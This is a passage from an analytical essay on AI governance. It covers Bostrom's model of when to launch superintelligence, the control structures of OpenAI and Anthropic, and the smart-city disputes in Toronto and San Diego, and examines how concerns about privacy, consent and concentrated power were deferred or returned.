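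The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of the waiting in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. In his January essay, Amodei asks governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", and Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has used such arguments against rules that were already remarkably surgical. His example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Amodei describes his feelings about the bill as mixed. The disagreement matters because people can say "not yet" either because they are waiting for evidence or because they want to avoid a rule. To tell which, we need to know beforehand what evidence would be enough.

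### What the later essays leave out

Amodei would let the government block a model only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The regulator could not block a model for making mass surveillance cheap, although he had called such surveillance a bright red line five months earlier. He leaves that problem to civil liberties law. This has some merit, since the same model can help a secret policeman and a doctor, and a ban on the use is more precise than a ban on the model. But it makes privacy depend on Congress, which, by his own account, can take several years to act while AI changes completely.

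His data broker proposal limits what the government can buy, but not what companies collect. When Amodei discusses the danger of manipulation, he points out that AI companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, but the June essay doesn't discuss what these companies may keep or use for training. A footnote in the January essay says that monitoring happens "in a privacy-preserving way" and gives no details. That may well be true, but the footnote assumes the problem is solved, and a reader has to take it on trust.

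Amodei also returns to clinical trials in June. He wants drug regulators to prepare for AI methods that could replace slow experiments. One is the synthetic control arm, a comparison group that researchers assemble from existing data so they need fewer volunteers. Another is analyzing large datasets for biological signs that a treatment works. He considers the danger that faster approval will let bad drugs through, but not whether patients agreed to this use of their data, which is the question purpose limitation addresses.

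The largest omission is whether people agree to the development of powerful AI at all. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and then authoritarian countries would go ahead anyway. He hopes only for a slight moderation, in which democracies deny chips to autocracies and spend the time they gain on safety. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei is affirming his commitment to the race and ruling out doing very much about it. If the technology is coming regardless, nobody's refusal could make a difference, and the question of consent is dropped without an answer. The argument from inevitability is also weaker coming from a company in the race, because that company's decision to continue helps make the outcome likely.

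### How Bostrom gets to 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more explicit about his assumptions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people should launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of people now alive count. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

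His simplest model has two numbers. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases the average person's remaining life if

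(1 − x) × 1400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. On these assumptions, superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy even if it were very likely to kill them all. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If the new medicine raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a launch at 97% risk. In his fuller models people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

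t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this comes out negative. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months.

That answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* usefully includes tables that show how each assumption affects the same case. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people also value additional years less the more they already have, the best delay is 1.1 years.

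### Who gets the 1,400 years

One assumption stays fixed in all of these models: every survivor gets the new medicine. Suppose instead that only a share s of the survivors gets it and the others live out their usual 40 years. The condition becomes

(1 − x) × [1400s + 40(1 − s)] > 40.

The limit is still 97% if everybody has access, but it falls to 77% if one survivor in ten does and to 25% if one in a hundred does. Control of the technology may determine who gets the medicine, so leaving out the concentration of power can change the result. In O'Neill's terms, a model that seemed to leave access out has assumed that everybody has it.

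An average also doesn't show who is harmed. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch kills, instead of the chance that it kills everyone. Under this reading, the formula would justify a launch that kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% 1,400 years each, because the average is then 42 years. Nozick's point about the separateness of persons applies fully here. When everyone faces the same gamble, each person at least has a chance of the longer life, but if we knew in advance who the 3% were, the others would die for their benefit with no such chance.

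Bostrom returns to distribution later in the paper. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch serves them better than it serves the young and comfortable. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, which would make the best launch date earlier. He also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, so the old have already had their share and the young have the most to lose. This would make the best date later, but Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

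All of this concerns who gains from an earlier or later launch date. Bostrom recognises that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that those who carry out the launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". He openly leaves these questions outside the paper's scope, even though the answers may be connected to the timing.

Bostrom's paper treats the risk of concentrated power unevenly. It lists 14 ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. If a pause exempted national security, work might move to the military and increase the risk of coups and concentrated power. Enforcing a pause might also require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. These are serious points, but the paper has no matching list of the ways in which a launch could concentrate power, so that danger appears mainly as a reason not to pause.

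Bostrom does not discuss consent to the risk in the main text. He works out what is in people's interest and notes in a footnote that their stated preferences may differ, for example because they have different beliefs about the danger or misunderstand their own interests. That is a reason to be careful with opinion polls, but it doesn't justify imposing the risk on people who refuse it. The comparison with surgery makes this easy to overlook, because a heart patient can decline an operation, whereas nobody could decline the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

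### The objections and Bostrom's replies

When Bostrom posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner choose the date of the operation. People want things that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as a future for their children or a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that a patient can still use an analysis of the risks. He was examining the consequences of different choices "independently of who (or what institution) one thinks ultimately ought to" make them. He also expects that whatever process settles the matter will be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. The reply works as a defence of the calculation, just as an epidemiologist can estimate infections without deciding what the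 police may read, but it does not resolve the question of consent.

Kulveit also objected to how people would use the result. The paper states that it does not by itself support any particular policy, but then sums up its practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards the capability and pause briefly before using it fully. Kulveit expected people to quote the slogan and the surgery metaphor as support for going faster, and to fall back on the narrow calculation when challenged.

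Bostrom answered the complaint about his narrow moral standpoint by saying that he does not regard it as the correct one. He wrote that if ethics is complicated, "we may need a divide and conquer strategy", in which people study one element at a time. He called the prediction that others would misuse the paper "plausible", adding that this happens with much of his work and that he has no particular talent for staying on message.

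Dividing a problem is a good method if someone later combines the parts. Bostrom had planned a second analysis starting from the risk to humanity's whole future. He wrote in his forum post that he set it aside for length and that it "might never get done". Until he or someone else writes it, people who cite the paper have half of the comparison he intended.

Oliver Habryka, another forum member, thought the paper itself blurs the distinction. He pointed to sentences that drop the condition, such as the one that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding "if only existing people count". He also argued that Bostrom should have examined the choice of moral standpoint, because it almost entirely determines the answer. Bostrom responded that philosophers often work out what follows from a position they do not hold, and that his earlier papers did the same for the interests of future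 generations. Both can be right, since philosophers are used to this practice and can supply the missing condition, but the paper is about a decision that affects everyone and many of its readers will not be philosophers.

Bostrom compares ordinary life, a very long life and death. Another commenter suggested a fourth outcome, in which the powerful get AI to obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others on the forum doubted that rich people would want servants once machines did everything better. Nobody there could settle how likely the fourth outcome is. But if some outcomes are worse than death, a formula that counts only years of life will set the acceptable risk too high.

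### Two national plans

A government has less excuse than a philosopher for postponing a rule, because it can pass the rule itself. The British *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) contains 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and the government took up all of them. One recommendation concerns a National Data Library that would open public datasets to AI researchers and companies, beginning with at least five. Clifford says the officials who choose the datasets should consider their economic and social value along with public trust, national security, privacy, ethics and data protection. Privacy is therefore one consideration among several, and he leaves officials to weigh them later. He treats concentrated power mostly as a question of national standing, and recommends a new government unit to increase Britain's stake in the most advanced AI.

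*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, begins with a policy of removing "red tape and onerous regulation". This wording treats rules as obstacles without first saying what they protect. The plan directs federal agencies to look for rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on AI funding. It also calls for the world's largest and best scientific datasets and says these should respect privacy and civil liberties, but it doesn't explain which aim should give way if they conflict. The plan supports open models, which anyone can download and run. That support could spread control over AI more widely, but the plan presents it mainly as a benefit to innovation and American influence.

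Lawmakers and officials did return to these constraints, but largely to loosen them. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, though the bill predated Clifford's plan. It introduced the list of automatically compatible reuses described earlier and gave organisations more freedom to let software make decisions about people without human involvement, subject to safeguards. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group, opposed this change because it weakened people's protection against automated decisions. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But by June 2026 the administration had also issued an order that Amodei welcomed as an incremental move towards a greater role for government in AI.

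### Counting what papers leave out

A few famous proposals may be unusual, so it helps to look at how researchers write when they are not trying to persuade the public. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading AI conferences. Only 1% of the papers discussed any potential for harm, but most also left out the benefits, with only 15% connecting the work to a need in society. The researchers were writing for other specialists about accuracy and efficiency, so the omission of harm shows what the field expected of a paper more than what they believed.

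In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature*, Kalluri and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40,000 computer-vision papers and patents citing them. Computer vision is the part of AI that interprets images. Most of the documents they examined closely described technology that could target human bodies or body parts. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Some authors wrote only of detecting "objects" when the objects included people, so a search for words such as "privacy" or "person" would miss what their work could do.

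This evidence is stronger than a count of missing words, because a patent shows that somebody saw a use for the research and tried to claim it. But a patent doesn't show whether a police force or company ever used the invention, whether the original researchers foresaw the use, or whether anyone asked the people in the images for consent.

Amodei's proposal to close the data broker loophole does return to a deferred concern, but only in writing, the lowest of the four degrees. It would become a binding rule if Congress passed it. Checking whether agencies followed the rule would require someone outside them to inspect what they buy, and repair would mean deleting the records they have already bought.

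## Company documents: promises about who controls powerful AI

AI companies can write limits on their own power into their charters and share structures without waiting for Congress, and courts and regulators may then enforce those limits. OpenAI and Anthropic are good test cases because the founders of both said they were building powerful AI for everyone's benefit, and both companies have since reorganised while raising very large sums from investors.

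### OpenAI's promises from 2015 to 2019

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced that they would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They also wanted AI to reach people as broadly and evenly as possible, so spreading power was then part of their argument for how AI would benefit people. The announcement was not legally binding, but OpenAI's nonprofit status was, because a charity may not pay its profits to private owners and a state attorney general can take it to court for misusing its assets.

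In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) for the benefit of all. It said it would avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But the word "unduly" left OpenAI to decide how much concentration was too much, and the Charter gave outsiders no way to overrule it.

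A year later OpenAI decided that it needed billions of dollars, more than it expected donors to give. It set up a company under the nonprofit's control in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. These contracts limited how much of the gains a few people could keep, but a handful of directors who chose their own successors still controlled the company.

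### What the attorneys general made binding

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, oversee charities on the public's behalf. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

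Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead that October, on conditions set out in Jennings's statement of no objection and Bonta's memorandum of understanding. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also notify Delaware before making significant changes to its governance.

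These conditions are binding and enforceable by public officials, but they do more for safety than for spreading power. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. All the others could sit on both boards, so most of the Foundation's directors could be overseeing a board they belonged to.

The restructuring also removed the limit on returns. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. If OpenAI one day had $10 trillion to distribute, and the old limits entitled investors and employees to $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion under the 2019 rules. A 26% stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. The Foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap by an amount nobody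 can yet calculate. Altman said the limits suited a world with one dominant AGI project, and that there are now several. Having several projects is a reason to worry less about one company taking everything, but several companies can still leave most people with very little.

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had abandoned the founding promise. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The verdict resolved Musk's claims as an early donor but did not make anyone else responsible for enforcing the promise, so enforcement still falls mainly to the two attorneys general. Other people can read the conditions and compare the two boards' lists of members, but they would find it much harder to learn whether the safety committee has ever objected to a release.

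### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and later gave a separate body the job of protecting its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this body as five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can balance the public's interests with those of its stockholders. They influence the company mainly by electing directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that, under the original schedule, they would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they have had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026. One of the four seats requires an additional approval.

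The trustees did not always use that right. One of the directors they had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on October 7, when the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, so the trust's directors no longer had a majority. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

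Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. She therefore learns in advance about appointments to the trust, which is supposed to watch the company she helps run, though the notice doesn't give her the power to block them.

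Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, puts AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, judging only by their backgrounds.

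### What the founders' single share decides

The offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced, so the control structure in the filing is now in force. It has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
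| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder resolutions. The founders have enough votes to win it on their own, and Anthropic cannot dilute their share of the vote by issuing more stock. In its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that their votes would usually not change the result.

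The founders can keep this power while owning little of Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. By that ratio, the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. At SpaceX, the example used in *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Musk controls more than 80% of the votes but also owns about 42% of the claim on cash flows. Anthropic's founders will have much less money at stake relative to their power. That weakens any financial motive to misuse it, but also means they would lose less from a bad decision.

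Their control ends only after the number of them in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days. The power has no sunset date on which anyone must justify renewing it, so three founders could keep it for decades. If no majority of the remaining founders agrees, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which gives the public some influence when the founders are divided. But if only three founders were left, two of them could decide every general vote.

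After the founders' share expires, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only part of the board in any one year. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### How the trust can be changed, and who can enforce it

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment in 2023 and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked.

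Before the offering, loops interpreted the company's charter to mean that nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock unless the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A voting agreement that might have bound the trustees in their choice of directors was not public either.

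Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. On this reading, the trust is better protected against outside investors than against the founders, whom it is supposed to check. The employees could refuse, but they work for the founders, and many of them own stock whose value depends on the company's growth.

Enforcement also depends mostly on insiders and investors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit and public benefit if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering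 price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. The listing therefore allowed more people to sue, but they would still face a difficult case, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

Someone who uses Anthropic's AI system, Claude, or loses a job to it cannot sue on this ground without owning stock. Unlike at OpenAI, no attorney general set conditions for the offering, because Anthropic was never a charity. The offering did give outsiders more information, since a listed company has to publish regular reports. Investors can also sue over false statements in its registration documents, so those statements carry more weight than a blog post about the same trust.

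### Insulation and dispersal

Both companies defend these structures by citing the danger of investor pressure. If shareholders could replace the board, they might push it to release a profitable model before its developers had made it safe. Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The worry about investors is serious. In June 2026, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argued that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. The founders' share has since made it much harder for outside investors to win a vote.

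Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns don't measure whether the companies kept their promises to anyone other than investors.

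Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, objects that the structure takes power from shareholders and gives it to a smaller group, the founders and trustees, whose judgments on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. Amodei himself had listed AI companies among the groups that might seize power.

Anthropic could fairly reply that giving Amazon or a pension fund more votes would not give the public a say, since shareholders are a small and mostly wealthy part of humanity and invest to make money. But this shows only that shareholder control is a poor way to disperse power. To disperse it, the company would need to let somebody outside the founding group block a decision. The trustees come closest to having that power, although Anthropic denies in its filing that they have authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz's *Wer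 bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust does so through the directors it elects. Those directors could block a dangerous release, but the public cannot remove them or the trustees who chose them.

The limit on concentrated power has returned at both companies as a binding rule, but in a narrower form. OpenAI promised in 2018 to avoid undue concentration of power anywhere, but officials can now enforce only a nonprofit's control over one company. Anthropic promised independent oversight and wrote it into its charter, then added a founders' majority that the original description of the trust did not mention.

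### Pressure from outside the charter

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, as its rules allowed. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. The staff and the largest investor could together make the board's main power almost unusable, which nobody could have learned from the 2019 structure.

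Directors also need to know what the company is doing. According to Gioino, former OpenAI board members testified in the Musk trial that Altman had misled them. The Charter's promises about safety had not changed when Jan Leike, who helped lead the company's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in TIME).

Fried and Reiter compare the AI companies to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract gave an independent board responsibility for its social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. The next year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories, and the independent board could only respond by suing Unilever.

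At Anthropic the pressure may come from suppliers. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the stock but have no general vote. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Contracts with suppliers determine when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used such terms to influence the company. The trust's directors will have enough votes to hold back a model if they ever want to, but they will have to decide while bills that the model's revenue would pay are coming due.

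## Case histories: smart-city projects in Toronto and San Diego

A technology company that wants to put sensors in a street needs land, permits or a contract from a public body, so people outside the company can refuse the project. In Toronto and San Diego, officials promoted the projects' benefits before anyone had settled who could use the data. Toronto's project ended before construction began. San Diego built its system, switched it off in 2020, approved a new one in 2023 and voted to end that one too in November 2026.

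### What Sidewalk Labs promised Toronto

In October 2017 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, would help plan Quayside, a new 12-acre neighbourhood on Toronto's waterfront. As the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila recounts in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (2025), the company's 200-page bid offered buildings that could change use during the day, tunnels where robots would carry away the rubbish, affordable housing and a new Canadian headquarters for Google.

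Much of Sidewalk Labs' plan for Toronto depended on sensors in walls and concrete, which the company called "ubiquitous sensing". One example was a thermostat that saves energy by predicting when people will be at home, which it can do only by tracking their habits. The company said from the start that it would not sell the data, but it could still use the data itself, for instance to improve products for other cities. Consent was also a problem. Unlike a phone app, which people can delete, the sensors would have been unavoidable for anyone crossing the district.

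Sidewalk Labs's partner was Waterfront Toronto, a corporation that the city, the province of Ontario and the federal government set up in 2001 to redevelop the shore. The three governments own it, but a board runs it, and it is exempt from their freedom of information rules. Ontario's auditor general found that Waterfront Toronto's staff were in frequent contact with Sidewalk Labs before the competition for the site opened. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* (2023), a study based on public meetings, project documents and 17 interviews, reports that the prime minister's office gave the board three days to review and accept the deal.

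The contracts also barred Waterfront Toronto from considering other partners until Sidewalk Labs had submitted its master plan, which it did in June 2019. Siemens had also bid for the site. For more than a year and a half, officials who disliked Sidewalk Labs's terms could compare them only with leaving the site empty, not with a rival offer.

### The data trust and Cavoukian's resignation

The partners took nearly nine months to publish details of their agreement, and then released a four-page summary. Sidewalk Labs presented its first proposal on data in October 2018, a year after the announcement. An independent body, the urban data trust, would control the "urban data" collected in Quayside, and nobody would own it. Any organisation that wanted to collect or use this data, including Sidewalk Labs, would first have to send the trust a risk assessment. Data that could no longer identify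 anyone would be freely available to everyone.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, was advising the company. She had helped develop privacy by design, the practice of building privacy into a system from the start. She wanted every company in the district to remove identifying details at the point of collection, for example inside a camera before any image leaves it. Sidewalk Labs agreed to do this itself, but said it could not impose the rule on other companies and left that decision to the trust. Cavoukian resigned within days. (Botero Arcila puts the resignation before the proposal, but the news reports cited for the two events date from October 21 and October 15.)

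Suppose a shop wanted cameras that recognise returning customers. Cavoukian's rule would prevent this, however profitable it was, because the cameras would have to discard the faces at once. Under Sidewalk Labs's plan, the shop could apply to the trust, whose charter would require it to consider privacy along with innovation, investment and the good of the community. The plan changed privacy from a fixed limit into one interest among several, and left the weighing to a body that did not yet exist.

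Sidewalk Labs reasonably argued that a private company should not make law for other companies, but its 2017 bid had proposed replacing Ontario's zoning and building rules within the district with an "outcome-based code". Under this code, a factory could open next to homes, and sensors would check whether it met minimum standards. According to *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?*, the company called the existing rules "outdated" and "restrictive", although they protect residents' daylight, quiet and privacy. This follows the pattern described earlier of treating a constraint as an obstacle to the benefit.

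Botero Arcila views the data plan more favorably, as sound and in line with the research of the time. But the plan was short on detail, and the idea was experimental. Similar trusts had worked in medicine and science, where they handle data for a defined purpose, but nobody had successfully run one for a place that collects data from everyone who walks through it.

### From #BlockSidewalk to the terms of October 2019

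In February 2019 opponents of the project launched a campaign called #BlockSidewalk, led by the open government advocate Bianca Wylie. Besides raising privacy concerns, they objected that Sidewalk Labs had no real experience of property development, and that residents still knew very little about the deal 16 months after the announcement.

In April the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) sued all three levels of government. It argued that Waterfront Toronto had no authority to approve data collection on this scale and that the project would violate constitutional rights. One person interviewed for *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* recalled that all but one of the Canadian experts the CCLA approached had refused to testify against the project. Sidewalk Labs had hired well-known academics as consultants, and several local experts had been hoping for research money or jobs. If this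 recollection is right, the company had gained some power over its potential critics before it had built anything.

Sidewalk Labs published its 1,500-page master plan in June. The project now covered 190 acres, nearly sixteen times the original site. The company promised to make 20% of the homes affordable and another 20% middle-income, and to attract $3.9 billion in financing and credit. In return it asked for discounted land, performance-based payments, and intellectual property and licensing rights in the data.

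Waterfront Toronto had new leaders by then. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, had fired its chief executive and chair after the auditor general's investigation. In October 2019 the board agreed to continue the project, but limited it to the original 12 acres and rejected the new governing bodies that Sidewalk Labs had proposed. It also insisted that Canada's privacy laws apply to all the data, and the urban data trust was dropped. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, before a court had ruled on the CCLA's case.

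### Three explanations for the withdrawal

Sidewalk Labs blamed the economic uncertainty caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. This is plausible, since in May 2020 nobody could predict the demand for new offices and flats in central Toronto. But the company had also just lost much of its control over the district and most of the land it wanted, going from 190 acres to 12. The smaller project may not have been worth the risk even without the pandemic.

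Many people suspected that the real cause was local opposition. Some of them regretted it because they thought privacy campaigners had deprived Toronto of affordable homes, jobs and a chance to cut carbon emissions. Botero Arcila agrees that the project could have made economic sense for the city. Still, the lost benefits were forecasts by a company that had never built a neighbourhood, and Toronto could have had affordable housing without sensors. The campaigners also had strong objections to secrecy and the use of public land, which would have held even if the data plan had been perfect.

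Botero Arcila argues that the project failed, "and perhaps had to fail", because there was no adequate law or public body to govern it. Canadian privacy law focuses on individuals and treats public and private organisations separately, so it is poorly suited to a street where a company collects data about everybody on behalf of a public corporation. Waterfront Toronto knew how to build parks and flood defences but had neither the expertise nor the authority to make rules about data. It also stood between the project and the city's elected politicians, who could avoid full responsibility for it. The company therefore wrote the limits on its own conduct, and residents had little reason to trust those limits.

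This explains why a respectable data plan reassured so few people. It explains less well why the project ended, because the legal gaps were just as wide in October 2019, when Waterfront Toronto agreed to go on. Better law might also have ended the project sooner. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* presents the failure as inevitable because the project's leaders put Alphabet's profits ahead of other aims. If that is true, a strict privacy law in 2017 would have kept Sidewalk Labs from bidding. Only the company's internal forecasts could show how much each reason mattered.

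### What returned in Toronto

Of the three concerns, the Toronto project returned most clearly to limiting concentrated power. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a private company, was set to plan the district, help govern it and profit from its data. Two years later a public corporation had taken back the land and rejected the new governing bodies. The 2018 plan addressed privacy in writing, and the October 2019 terms would have made privacy part of a binding contract if the partners had signed one. The project hardly returned to consent. About 11,000 people had visited Sidewalk Labs's exhibition by mid-2019, and many attended public consultations, but nobody proposed a way for a person to refuse the sensors. The district never opened, so its practices could not be observed and there was no residents' data to delete.

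Canada has made little progress in closing the legal gap, despite the uproar. The federal government proposed a major reform of its privacy law in 2020, but the bill died when an election was called in 2021, and its successor died in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended. Later that year, Botero Arcila still considered the existing laws unfit for citywide data collection. Toronto adopted a Digital Infrastructure Plan that requires city departments buying smart-city products to give priority to open-source technology their own staff can maintain. This makes the city less dependent on any one supplier, but it doesn't determine what the sensors may record.

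### San Diego's first streetlight cameras

San Diego agreed in 2016 to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The city's Sustainability Department pitched them as part of the world's largest smart-city platform, which would tell residents about traffic and free parking spaces. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the campaign group PANA republished, gives the number of streetlights as 3,000 and says that policing was not their purpose. Cities Today's *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances* gives the number as 3,200 and lists public safety among the original aims, along with saving money and improving mobility. If public safety was an original aim, the city had at least allowed for police use, but nobody had asked residents whether they wanted that.

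The police took more than a year to realise that the streetlights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, and by 2020 had used it in hundreds of investigations. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2023) counted 56 homicides or attempted homicides, 55 robberies or burglaries and 55 assaults with a weapon. One case was a shooting that killed a worker at a fried chicken restaurant in November 2019. The cameras also filmed a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy.

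These figures show that detectives found the cameras useful, but not how many of the crimes would have gone unsolved without them, which we would need to know to measure the benefit. Police also looked at footage 35 times for evidence against people suspected of crimes during the 2020 protests that followed George Floyd's murder. A resident who had accepted a parking sensor could reasonably see that as a different kind of use. It fits Koops's definition of function creep well, because the equipment stayed the same and the public was slow to notice that its use had changed.

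Privacy groups, civil rights groups and technology experts jointly opposed the cameras, and in 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the city to deactivate them until it had passed a surveillance ordinance. This reversed the usual sequence, since the city now had to set rules before it could have the benefits. But the order also covered the sensors, so the city gave up the traffic data that had been the original reason for the project.

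### The ordinance and the return of the cameras

Writing the ordinance took two years. In June 2022, according to the San Diego Reader, the council voted 5–4 to amend the draft after the police asked for changes at the last minute. It passed the law that August. Before the city may use a surveillance technology, staff must hold community meetings and submit an impact report and a use policy. A Privacy Advisory Board then reviews the technology, and the council votes on it. According to Cities Today, the council must also review every approved technology each year.

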